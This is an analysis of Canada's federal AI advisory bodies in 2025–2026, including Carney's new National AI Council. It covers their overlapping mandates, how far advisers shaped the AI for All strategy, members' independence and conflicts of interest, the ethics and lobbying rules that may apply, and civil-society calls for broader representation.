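| AI and Labour Advisory Council | Announced in May 2026 | Solomon's ministry | Effects on workers | Standing body | No official records found |
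| Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture | Members named on 19 November 2026 | The government and the cultural sector | Arts, media and creative work | No end date; members rotate | List of members |
| The council | 2 October 2026 | The government, with Carney helping to set the agenda | AI for All and issues that cross departments | None found | Launch release; no meeting records found |

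### The two older bodies at ISED

The ISED terms of reference for the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence list eight subjects, including adoption, computing power, safety research, standards and the government's own use of AI. The last is any other matter relevant to AI policy, so the remit covers anything Carney's council might discuss. ISED prepares the Advisory Council's meetings and may direct its program of work.

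On 6 March 2025, then innovation minister François-Philippe Champagne changed the older body's membership and launched the safety group, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). The older body gained executives from companies such as Cohere, Canadian Tire and the Edmonton startup AltaML. Leading researchers joined the safety group under Yoshua Bengio. They give technical advice on AI risks and suggest research priorities to the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

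Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies*, thought the split reflected the government's two priorities of encouraging businesses to use AI and building public trust in it. Nicole Janssen of AltaML expected the business members to press for speed. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, a member of the safety group, said that "no one actually has a good plan" for where AI is taking society. Separate groups can examine their subjects in more depth, but neither has to persuade the other. Carney's council again brings investors and safety researchers together in one group.

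The public record of the older body has large gaps. ISED promises to post a summary after each meeting, but it posted none for the 19 months between the meetings of 24 November 2023 and 25 June 2025, and none has been found for any later meeting. At its normal pace, the body would have met at least six times in those 19 months. Either it stopped meeting for long periods or ISED stopped publishing the summaries.

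### The task force and the October 2025 consultation

Solomon launched the AI Strategy Task Force on 26 September 2025. The Government of Canada (2025) gave it a "time-limited mandate" to help write the new strategy, and said the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence would keep advising, including on how to implement it. The task force's 28 members split into groups on eight themes, from research to security. They were to consult their networks in October and report in November.

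Members of Canada's AI task force submitted 32 separate reports rather than a joint one, with some members writing more than one. This gave the government a long list of ideas to choose from. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, based on a reading of all 348 pages, found that the members largely agreed on the problems but often disagreed on the remedies.

The public had the same 30 days to respond. The government published its summary on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa called the timelines unrealistic. She pointed out that the task force's reports came out months late but the public got no extension, and that short deadlines favour people with time and resources.

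Officials used AI to sort the responses. In *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, BetaKit objected that the summary gave little of the underlying data or method. For instance, the summary reported that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent without showing how many had done so. Without those details, the public's influence is almost impossible to trace. The task force's signed reports are much better evidence because each idea is attributed to a named person.

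### The labour and culture councils

In May 2026 Solomon said he was about to set up a labour advisory group (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa to enlist advisors on AI’s impact on workers*). His office described it as a "standing consultation mechanism between labour and the AI ministry" (BetaKit, *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*).

The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) announced on 7 October that it had taken part in the group's first meeting. L'Écho de Laval dates the meeting to 5 October, although the file name of CUPE's photograph gives September. The members are Solomon, Senator Hassan Yussuff, Secretary of State for Labour John Zerucelli and representatives of 12 unions. Because Solomon is both a member and the minister who wants the advice, the unions can put their demands to him directly.

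At the meeting, CUPE asked for changes to Bill C-36, the privacy bill, that would ban continuous surveillance of workers and bar employers from using automated systems to discipline or fire people. Parliament hasn't passed the bill yet, so outsiders will be able to check whether the final text includes either ban.

The culture body grew out of a summit in Banff in March 2026. Marc Miller and Solomon named its members and convened its first meeting on 19 November, according to Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026). That release lists 12 people, including a music publisher, a law professor and a researcher at the video game company Ubisoft. BetaKit's *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture* (Nichols, 2026) gives the number as 14. It may have counted the two ministers, but the official list is the better source.

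### "Build on, rather than replace"

ISED promised to "build on, rather than replace" the work of its two older bodies, which means that both continue. "Build on" is vaguer, but presumably means that Carney's advisers should start from what the others have already worked out. For example, if the safety group had compared five ways to test chatbots for children, the council could go straight to choosing one. But the council's members would need to see that comparison, and no published rule requires ISED to send it to them.

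For now, the visible connection is people who sit on more than one body. At least four of the council's 13 members have served on another:

- **Yoshua Bengio** chairs the safety group and belongs to the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence.
- **Valérie Pisano**, who runs the Mila institute, also belongs to the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence.
- **Ajay Agrawal**, an economist at the University of Toronto, was on the task force.
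- **Patrick Pichette** was on the task force before he became head of Digital Transformation Canada.

The older bodies also share members with each other. Diane Gutiw and Olivier Blais co-chair the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and served on the task force, as did Natiea Vinson, whom ISED's *Member biographies* also lists. Elissa Strome of CIFAR sits on both ISED panels. Shared members make it easy to pass on information, but a minister who hears the same advice from three bodies may think three groups reached it independently, when one respected person took it to all of them.

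The mandates overlap most on AI for All. The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence is supposed to advise on implementing it, the culture body is to "guide implementation" in its own field, and the National Council is to advise on both its implementation and its evolution.

Suppose a Montreal company uses AI to copy actors' voices and dub films into French. The culture body might recommend that the company get each actor's consent and pay for the copy. The labour body might want employers to negotiate with the actors' union first. The safety group might worry about fraud using stolen voices and ask for a hidden marker in every recording. The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence might prefer a voluntary standard, and Carney's council might see the company as a future national champion that needs fewer rules.

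No published rule determines whose advice would prevail. None is legally necessary, because Miller and Solomon could accept or reject any of it. In practice, the lack of a rule gives ministers more freedom, since they can probably find one body among the five that supports what they already wanted to do.

The two-year terms of members who joined the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 should end in March 2027. If the government neither renews them nor names successors, the new council will have replaced the old one in practice, despite the phrase "rather than replace."

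### Advice that reappeared in government plans

Several of the task force's ideas resemble later government announcements. Agrawal proposed five "moonshot" projects, each with a single goal that depended on AI. Each project would help many Canadians and do something the private sector couldn't. His examples included much shorter health-care waits and fewer Grade 3 pupils below the expected standard. The following June, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada announced the AI Missions Program, with health as its first subject.

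Agrawal's proposal only partly resembles what the government has funded. He wanted five projects with one objective each, and the government has funded one mission with several objectives. The idea may also not have come from him. Another member, the technology executive Cari Covent, proposed "AI Mission Canada" programs, such as tools to cut hospital waits, and that name is closer to the one the government chose.

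Michael Bowling of the University of Alberta, who holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, asked the government to expand the chairs program, which funds leading researchers. AI for All raises the number of chairs from 130 to nearly 200. This matches his request exactly, but it is weak evidence that he influenced the decision, because the program already existed and officials writing a new AI strategy would have had to decide its future even if he had not written to them.

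Taylor Owen's advice in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* most closely matches a bill. He argued that the government could carry out most of his recommendations through two existing proposals: an online harms law that also covered AI platforms, and a new consumer privacy law. According to BetaKit's digest, he also wanted a Digital Safety Commission that could receive complaints and investigate harms. Bill C-34 covers chatbots and would create a commission of that name.

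But the previous government's online harms bill had already proposed a Digital Safety Commission in 2024. Owen's influence is more plausible on chatbots, though he was not the only person to raise the issue. Doyin Adeyemi, a student at the University of Toronto, recommended a chatbot safety law like California's to protect young people. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, months after both wrote, may have influenced ministers more than either of them did.

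At an April 2023 meeting that Champagne attended, members of the older advisory body suggested watermarks for AI content and an immediate public awareness campaign. AI for All, published more than three years later, promises work on watermarks and a National AI Literacy Initiative. It is unclear whether the 2023 advice influenced either commitment, and by then the task force's Gutiw had also called for a national effort on AI literacy.

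### Advice the government left out

Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, recommended an independent regulator, ombudsman or commissioner to monitor the government's own use of AI. She also wanted "red lines", meaning uses so risky or poorly understood that nobody should deploy AI for them. AI for All promises high standards and human oversight in the public service, but its measures on safety and public services include neither idea. The Treasury Board's directive addresses some of the same concerns, but it leaves the government to supervise itself.

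NUPGE's *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026) made a broader complaint on 9 June. Bert Blundon, the president of this federation of public-sector unions, said people needed "strong legislation and regulation", which was missing. The government answered part of his complaint the next day by introducing the online safety bill. But the bill deals with online services, so it would not create the watchdog over government departments that Wells wanted.

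The strategy's protection measures also omit strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm its product caused even if nobody could prove carelessness. Strict liability is among the main themes in ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, the government's account of the consultation. The account also includes a call for "risk-based certification", which is much less demanding for companies, and the government did adopt a certification program.

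One or more members of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence suggested in April 2023 that Ottawa tax systems that replace human beings. The meeting summary doesn't show how many members supported the idea. The government took nearly the opposite approach in AI for All, which uses tax credits and deductions to encourage businesses to invest, though it also says that AI should assist workers instead of displacing them.

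Even welcome advice can fail, as it did with AIDA, the AI bill that died in January 2025. At that same meeting, members discussed the importance of campaigning publicly for the bill's swift passage, which Champagne already supported because the bill was his.

### How much a match proves

Daniel Debow, who chairs the pro-growth group Build Canada, told Solomon not to revive AIDA, and Solomon hasn't. Debow's advice does not appear to explain that decision, because Solomon had already said in September 2025, before Debow's submission, that he would not bring the law back wholesale. Debow also urged him to "avoid new regulations", as The Logic reported, but the government introduced two bills containing many new regulations.

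Most other matches can't be checked this way, because nobody outside government knows what officials had planned before they read the reports. BetaKit's digest alone contains more than 80 suggestions, so almost any strategy would have matched several by chance. Some of the suggestions also contradict each other. The government couldn't both avoid new regulations, as Debow wanted, and create Wells's regulator.

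Advice can also influence a strategy without matching anything in it. If an adviser talked Solomon out of an expensive program that wouldn't have worked, the strategy would contain no sign of it, though the advice might have been very useful. Comparing drafts of AI for All from before and after the task force reported would resolve much of this uncertainty. So would a public reply to each recommendation, which the government has never promised.

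The evidence is consistent with advisers having modest influence. They were most successful when they asked for more of something the government already favoured, such as research chairs, and least successful when they asked it to accept an outside oversight body. These are only a few cases, and the bills suggest that ministers will consider binding rules for companies. On this record, a proposal from the new council to expand the Compute Access Fund would be much more likely to succeed than one for an independent inspector of Pichette's projects.

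### Does Ottawa need another advisory body?

David Naylor, a former president of the University of Toronto and one of the government's own advisers, told Solomon to avoid launching new AI agencies and structures. He proposed a single, time-limited high-level group to study other countries' plans and write a better one for Canada. The government has since added three advisory bodies, none with a known end date.

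Duplication adds work for officials and experts. If each of the five bodies met five times a year, officials would have to prepare 25 meetings, many of them on related subjects. Bengio already sits on three of these bodies. Given the long gaps in the older body's record, it is also unclear why the government didn't repair that one first, since it had a broad mandate, published rules and some of the same members.

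Judging by their published descriptions, none of the other bodies reports to the Prime Minister. They advise ministers, departments, the safety institute or the government in general. Only the new council has staff in the Privy Council Office and, as BNN Bloomberg reported, an agenda that Carney helps to set. No document formally requires the council to report to him, but it plainly has better access to him than the others do. That matters in a dispute such as the one over copied voices, where Miller and Solomon might each prefer a different body's advice.

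This is a good argument for giving Carney direct access to outside experts, but a weaker one for creating a new group. The older body already advises the whole government as well as the minister, so Carney could have asked it to brief him, or moved its staff to the Privy Council Office. A new council let him start with different people, such as Jody Thomas and Michelle Zatlyn. He could have added them to the older body, but it would still have belonged to ISED, and other ministers might have taken it less seriously.

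The duplication would do less harm if the government published a list of each body's responsibilities. ISED can already invite outsiders to the older body's meetings, so it could invite someone from the council, and Carney could invite Gutiw or Blais to the council's meetings.

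## How independent and how representative the council is

The government has promised that the council's advice will be independent and draw on a wide range of experience. Both promises depend on the 13 people Carney chose. The Prime Minister of Canada's release lists their names but not their jobs. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Riehl, 2026), a news report published the same afternoon, gives a post or background for all of them.

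### The members

| Background | Member | Main post |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Yoshua Bengio | Scientific director of LawZero |
| Research | Gillian Hadfield | Professor of AI alignment and governance, Johns Hopkins University |
| Research | Valérie Pisano | President and chief executive of Mila |
| Finance and investment | Ajay Agrawal | Co-founder of Intrepid Growth Partners, an investment firm; economist at the University of Toronto |
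| Finance and investment | John Graham | President and chief executive of CPP Investments, which invests the Canada Pension Plan's money |
| Finance and investment | Jordan Jacobs | Co-founder and managing partner of Radical Ventures, an investment firm |
| Finance and investment | Louis Vachon | Former head of the National Bank of Canada |
| Technology business and consulting | Sanja Fidler | Chief executive of Veeda AI; associate professor at the University of Toronto |
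| Technology business and consulting | Eric Lamarre | Special adviser at the consulting firm McKinsey |
| Technology business and consulting | Michelle Zatlyn | Co-founder of Cloudflare |
| Government | Patrick Pichette (ex officio) | Chief executive of Digital Transformation Canada |
| Government | Thomas Pitfield | Senator; Carney's former principal secretary |
| Government | Jody Thomas | Former national security adviser |

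By a rough grouping, business people hold seven of the 13 seats, or five if Agrawal and Fidler, who also teach, count as researchers. Fidler used to lead a laboratory at Nvidia, and her new company develops models to control "physical AI", such as robots.

Bengio and Hadfield are the members best known for work on the dangers of AI and how to govern it. ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* describes Bengio as the world's most cited computer scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Hadfield is a law professor who, according to Dino, studies how to design legal and technical systems for AI and how to build AI that understands and responds to human values.

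### Four meanings of "independent"

The council does much better on some kinds of independence than on others: independence from the government, independence from the companies its advice affects, freedom to choose its subjects, and freedom to publish.

Most members don't need Carney's approval to make a living. Pichette is the only one who works for a minister. Graham's organisation belongs to the state, but by law the government can't direct its investments. Government funding may make the researchers less independent, though. Riehl links to BetaKit reports that Bengio's LawZero received $300 million in backing from Canada and Germany, and that Pisano's Mila was negotiating new federal funding. People who run an institute have a reason to avoid criticising the government while they are waiting for its money.

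The council is not independent of the AI industry. Jacobs and Agrawal invest in AI companies, and Fidler runs one. Zatlyn's company sells internet services, and Lamarre advises McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI. Dino reports that Hadfield is a part-time visiting researcher at Google and was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. These ties are public and ordinary for people at the top of the field, but several members would gain if the government spent more on AI.

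Carney helps to set the agenda, so the council does not fully control which subjects it takes up. Ireland gave its AI Advisory Council more freedom. According to the Oireachtas (2024), the Irish parliament, the Irish council answers specific requests from the government but also develops and delivers its own program of advice. Its members can therefore work on a subject that worries them even if ministers would prefer to avoid it.

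It is also unclear whether the council can publish its views, whereas the Irish body has an explicit role in public communication. In Canada, public disagreement is most likely to come from an individual member. Bengio speaks to governments and journalists around the world, and would be hard to keep quiet if he thought the country was making a dangerous mistake. But members may have agreed to keep the discussions confidential, in which case he could repeat his general views but not reveal what the council had told Carney.

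### The argument that it isn't independent

Critics can point out that the Prime Minister picked the council's members and helps to set their agenda, that one member used to be his principal secretary, and that some members work in AI or invest in it. It is debatable how much this shows about the council's independence and representativeness.

Outside experts can disagree with the government that appointed them, as judges regularly do. Unlike judges, who have secure jobs, council members can, as far as anyone knows, be replaced at any time. But most of them have good positions elsewhere and would lose little if Carney dropped them.

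A better version of the objection is that a prime minister doesn't need to pressure advisers if he picks people who already agree with him. Riehl reports, for instance, that Pichette had recommended as a member of the AI task force that Canada announce its intention to become the world's lowest-cost provider of safe data centre infrastructure. That advice suits a government that wants more data centres. But a prime minister who wanted only enthusiasts would not have chosen Bengio, who has warned for years that advanced AI could escape human control.

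Carney can influence the council's agenda without determining its advice. If he asked how to speed up the use of AI in hospitals, members could tell him that hospitals should test it more carefully first. But their freedom to disagree doesn't address the problem of subjects he leaves off the agenda.

Pitfield is the hardest case to judge. A principal secretary is one of a prime minister's closest political advisers, so other members may assume that anything they say in front of him will reach Carney. They might hold back, or drop an idea because Pitfield looked doubtful. But he has less to lose than most political allies, because senators can stay until they are 75 and a prime minister can't remove them. He may also be more willing than a stranger to tell Carney he is wrong. He has one of 13 seats, though the worry would be much more serious if he turned out to be the chair.

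Most people who know how an AI company raises money have done it themselves, so that expertise usually comes with business interests. A rule against any connection with the industry would exclude not only Jacobs but also Fidler and Hadfield, and would leave the council with a much weaker understanding of the technology.

The usual way to limit bias is to balance members with different interests against each other, which works only when those interests conflict. Two investors who back rival companies will probably notice each other's bias if the council discusses which company deserves support. But both gain if the government decides to spend another billion dollars on AI companies, and researchers whose institutes receive part of the money may not object either. On such questions the council needs members who gain nothing from the spending, and Thomas may be one of the few.

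People can disagree with a safety expert about what is good for the public. Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results AI companies must achieve and licenses private firms to check that they do. Coleman (2026), a critic who writes a political newsletter, objects to this in *They Put the Foxes on the AI Council and Called It Independent*, comparing it to a company hiring its own inspector. The comparison is a little unfair, since the government could take away the licence of an inspector who was too lenient. But the inspectors would still compete for the companies' business, so the government would have to watch them closely.

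Together the four facts show that the council is not independent in the way a court or an auditor general is. They give outsiders a good reason to ask for disclosure, because without it nobody can tell a biased recommendation from a sound one. They don't show that the council's advice will be wrong or that Carney will dictate it.

### An investor advises on national champions

According to Hemmadi, Jacobs's firm was an early investor in Cohere and Waabi, two of Canada's major AI startups, and is raising a US$4-billion fund for late-stage companies. The government's planned $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund could buy shares in similar companies. Nothing published indicates that the council has discussed the government's fund or that Jacobs has done anything improper, but any investor in that position would face a conflict of interest.

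This investor's firm owns a tenth of an AI company worth $1 billion. Carney asks the council how to spend the $500 million, and the investor recommends a few large purchases of shares in the most mature companies. The government follows the advice and buys newly issued shares in this company, at a price that values the existing ones at $1.3 billion. On paper, the firm's stake rises from $100 million to $130 million.

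The other members can't tell how much of the investor's advice comes from experience and how much from the $30 million. The investor may still be right. A few large purchases might do more for Canada than a hundred small ones, and someone who has financed startups for 20 years would know.

Disclosure helps with conflicts of interest. If an investor on the council discloses a stake before the discussion begins, the members can put the same question to someone without one, and Carney can take the stake into account when he judges the investor's answer. Disclosure takes little effort and lets the council keep using the investor's knowledge. But the other members have to guess how far to discount the advice, and they may be too polite to discount it at all.

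Stepping aside works best when the council compares particular companies, because the investor can leave and nobody argues for their own holdings. It works less well for general advice, such as "choose a few mature companies", which favours the investor's firm over funds that back younger companies without naming any company. If the investor left every discussion of national champions, Agrawal might have to leave as well, and the council would lose the members who know most about the subject. Answering factual questions and then leaving the room would be a suitable compromise for investors, as it would for Pichette.

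Neither remedy deals with inside information. The investor might hear in January that the government plans to favour robotics companies in April, and their firm could buy into some of them in February. A rule against using confidential information would forbid this, but it is hard to enforce because the firm could say it had already planned the purchases. The government could reduce the risk by telling members about such plans only when it needed their advice on them.

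### The rules on members' interests

It is unclear which federal ethics rules bind the council's members, partly because the government has not published the terms of their appointment. The answers below are interpretations of the general law, and no official has confirmed that they apply to the council.

The Conflict of Interest Act covers ministers, their staff and most people whom cabinet appoints by order in council. No order appointing the council's members has been found. The act also covers part-time and unpaid advisers, but only if they hold a position in a minister's office. The council's members advise the Prime Minister but do not appear to work in his office, so the act probably does not apply to most of them.

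Under an order in council, members would have to step aside where they had a conflict and could not use inside information for private gain. They would probably still not have to publish their investments, because the act generally requires that only of full-time appointees and of part-time appointees who receive an annual salary and benefits.

Two members are in a different position. Pichette, as head of a federal organisation, is very likely subject to the act already. Pitfield must follow the Senate's ethics code, under which senators report their interests to an ethics officer, who publishes a summary.

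The Lobbying Act applies to people who lobby federal officials for pay. An investor who answers Carney's questions at a meeting is probably advising him rather than lobbying. If the same investor later phones Solomon to ask for money for a company that the investor's firm partly owns, the firm may have to register. The act may also cover lobbying of council members, because it counts anyone a minister appoints to a public body as a public office holder. A company that hired a consultant to win over a council member might therefore have to report this in the public registry.

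The Access to Information Act gives the public limited access to the council's records because it covers the Privy Council Office (PCO) but not the Prime Minister's Office. For $5, anyone in Canada can ask the PCO for the council's agendas, meeting dates or members' travel costs. Officials could withhold most of the council's advice, but a list of dates would show whether it has met. The public generally could not use the Act to get a document held only in the Prime Minister's Office.

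Searches up to early December found no declaration of interests made by members in their council role. Coleman wants the government to publish every conflict of interest. This is his most practical demand, because Carney could meet most of it by publishing a two-page list of the members' outside jobs and investments. He would not need a new law, only the members' consent, which he could make a condition of membership.

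### The letter from AI by All

Other critics are more concerned with who is missing from the council than with what its members own. The fullest version of this complaint is AI by All's *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, an open letter from October to Carney, Solomon, Mélanie Joly and the council's members. The campaign welcomes the council and recognises its members' experience, but wants to change who sits on it and how it works.

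In a 16-page visual analysis, the campaign sorted the members by main sector. It found substantial representation from government, academia, finance, technology, AI research and consulting, but nobody clearly designated to represent civil society, meaning charities, advocacy groups and community organisations. It also found no dedicated seats for Indigenous peoples, labour, disability communities, young people or "equity-seeking communities", a Canadian term for groups that face discrimination. The table of members above supports this. Some members may belong to these groups, but none sits on the council to represent one.

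AI by All also argues that the council lacks knowledge of the history of social policy, the effects of technology on young people's mental health, the environmental costs of AI, and how inequality becomes embedded in institutions. This criticism is harder to answer than the letter's point about seats, because the council is supposed to help ensure that all Canadians prosper from AI, yet it has three members from investment firms and a pension fund and apparently no specialist in poverty, child development or the environment.

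The letter then quotes Carney's statement that Canadians need to be able to trust that AI "will be governed in ways that reflect our values". The campaign argues that the failed AI bill, the 30-day consultation of 2025 and the belief that AI literacy will win people over have all fallen short of that standard.

Its first demand is for more representation. It calls on the government to work out Indigenous participation with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments and organisations on a "Nation-to-Nation" basis. Separately, it calls for places for workers, young people, disabled people and groups that face discrimination, and for civil society, non-profits, human rights organisations, independent media and groups that work directly with affected communities.

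The letter also repeats a call for permanent, structured participation from an earlier campaign, *Canada's AI—Our Voices, Our Future*, which had written to the government about the AI task force in 2025. *Canada’s AI—Our Voices, Our Future* contains more specific proposals:

- a standing Civil Society and Communities Council with its own budget, which would jointly approve measures of public participation and safety before the task force finished its recommendations
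- regional town halls and online discussions, with translation and accessible formats
- a plain-language summary of how each proposal would affect marginalised groups, workers and the environment
- a public log of whom the government consulted, what evidence it used and which disagreements remained
- a review after 12 months

The public log would be useful even if Carney changed none of the members. Outsiders could use it to trace a recommendation from the council to a decision, which they could not do with most of the task force's advice. Recording disagreements might make members more cautious, but the log could leave out their names.

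It is not clear how many people support the new letter. Its website showed no signatures on 14 October, but this is weak evidence because the letter links to a newspaper column from 12 October, so it had probably been online for two days at most. No list of organisers or signatories has been found since. The letter calls the 2025 campaign "our earlier civil-society engagement", so some of the same people are probably behind both. By comparison, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Civil society launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026) reports that more than 160 organisations and experts signed a protest letter about the government's consultation in October 2025.

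The searches found no government reply to AI by All. The government would probably say that workers and artists have their own advisory councils, both mentioned in The Canadian Press's report on Carney's role. That is a fair answer for unions and the arts, although neither council has the same access to the Prime Minister. It does not cover disabled people, young people or Indigenous peoples, because none of the five federal AI advisory bodies is specifically for them.

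### Seats for groups or seats for knowledge

Critics of the council often ask for both representation and expertise, which are easy to confuse. A union president who sits on a council represents workers because they elected the president and can choose someone else. A labour economist may know far more about how automation affects wages but does not represent anyone.

Darpan Magazine quoted Teresa Scassa's complaint that the 2025 task force had "no experts in labour and employment issues". Yet according to Future of Good's *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*, the task force included representatives from the Canadian Union of Public Employees and the First Nations Technology Council. Labour may therefore have had a representative but not the kind of expert Scassa wanted. Carney chose no one from a union or a First Nations organisation for the new council,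 even though critics had called the task force "industry-dominated".

One argument for choosing members for their knowledge, rather than to represent organisations, is that the council only gives advice and Canadians already have elected representatives in Parliament. If Carney wants to know whether a safety test is reliable, he needs someone who understands the test. Delegates may also feel obliged to defend their organisation's position even after hearing a good argument against it.

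Size is another problem. Adding one seat for each of the nine kinds of group in AI by All's first demand would expand the council from 13 members to 22, and separate seats for First Nations, Inuit and Métis would bring it to 25. With 25 members, each would have less than five minutes to speak in a two-hour meeting.

But a council chosen for expertise doesn't need so many members from business. Tech Policy Press' *Canada Needs Independent Researchers to Get AI Policy Right* accepts that companies have an important role in Canada's AI policy, but argues that researchers who focus on democracy and rights should balance them. Adding two or three such researchers would answer much of the criticism without making the council unmanageable.

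The case for representation is strongest where the people affected know something that experts tend to miss. For example, an AI hiring tool that scores recorded interviews might treat long pauses as a sign of poor preparation. An engineer might not notice the problem, but someone who stammers would spot it immediately. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *From AI for Some to AI for All* reports that nearly 8 million Canadians aged 15 and over, or 27 percent, have a disability, and argues that developers have to work with disabled people if AI is to work for everyone. Their needs differ enormously, so a single council member could not speak for all of them, but an organisation with many disabled members could at least consult its membership.

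Representation also matters because many of the council's questions are not technical. Experts can estimate how many jobs a faster rollout would eliminate, but they have no special authority to decide how many lost jobs are acceptable. If only people who are likely to benefit from AI advise on such questions, everyone else has little reason to trust the result. That should worry the government, which calls trust the "north star" of its strategy.

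Indigenous peoples have a separate claim to be consulted, which a seat on the council would not satisfy. The constitution protects their existing rights, and the government has a legal duty to consult them when it considers a decision that could harm those rights. Before backing a data centre that would draw water from a river on a First Nation's territory, for example, the government would have to consult that First Nation directly, and a council member from another nation could not stand in for it. AI by All reflects this by calling for a distinct process.

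Ireland combines the two approaches. Its Department of Enterprise says the members of the Irish AI council come from academia, business, law, security, the social sciences, economics and civil society. A minister appointed them, so they are not delegates in the full sense, but they represent a much broader mix of fields than the members of Canada's council.

Carney could do something similar by adding a labour economist, a child psychologist and a leader from a disability organisation, which would bring the council to 16 members. He could then ask a larger companion body, like the one civil society groups proposed in 2025, to comment on the council's main recommendations before ministers decide. That would delay the advice by a few weeks. The delay would be too long for an urgent security problem, but a plan to meet the business adoption target could easily wait because the target runs until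 2034.
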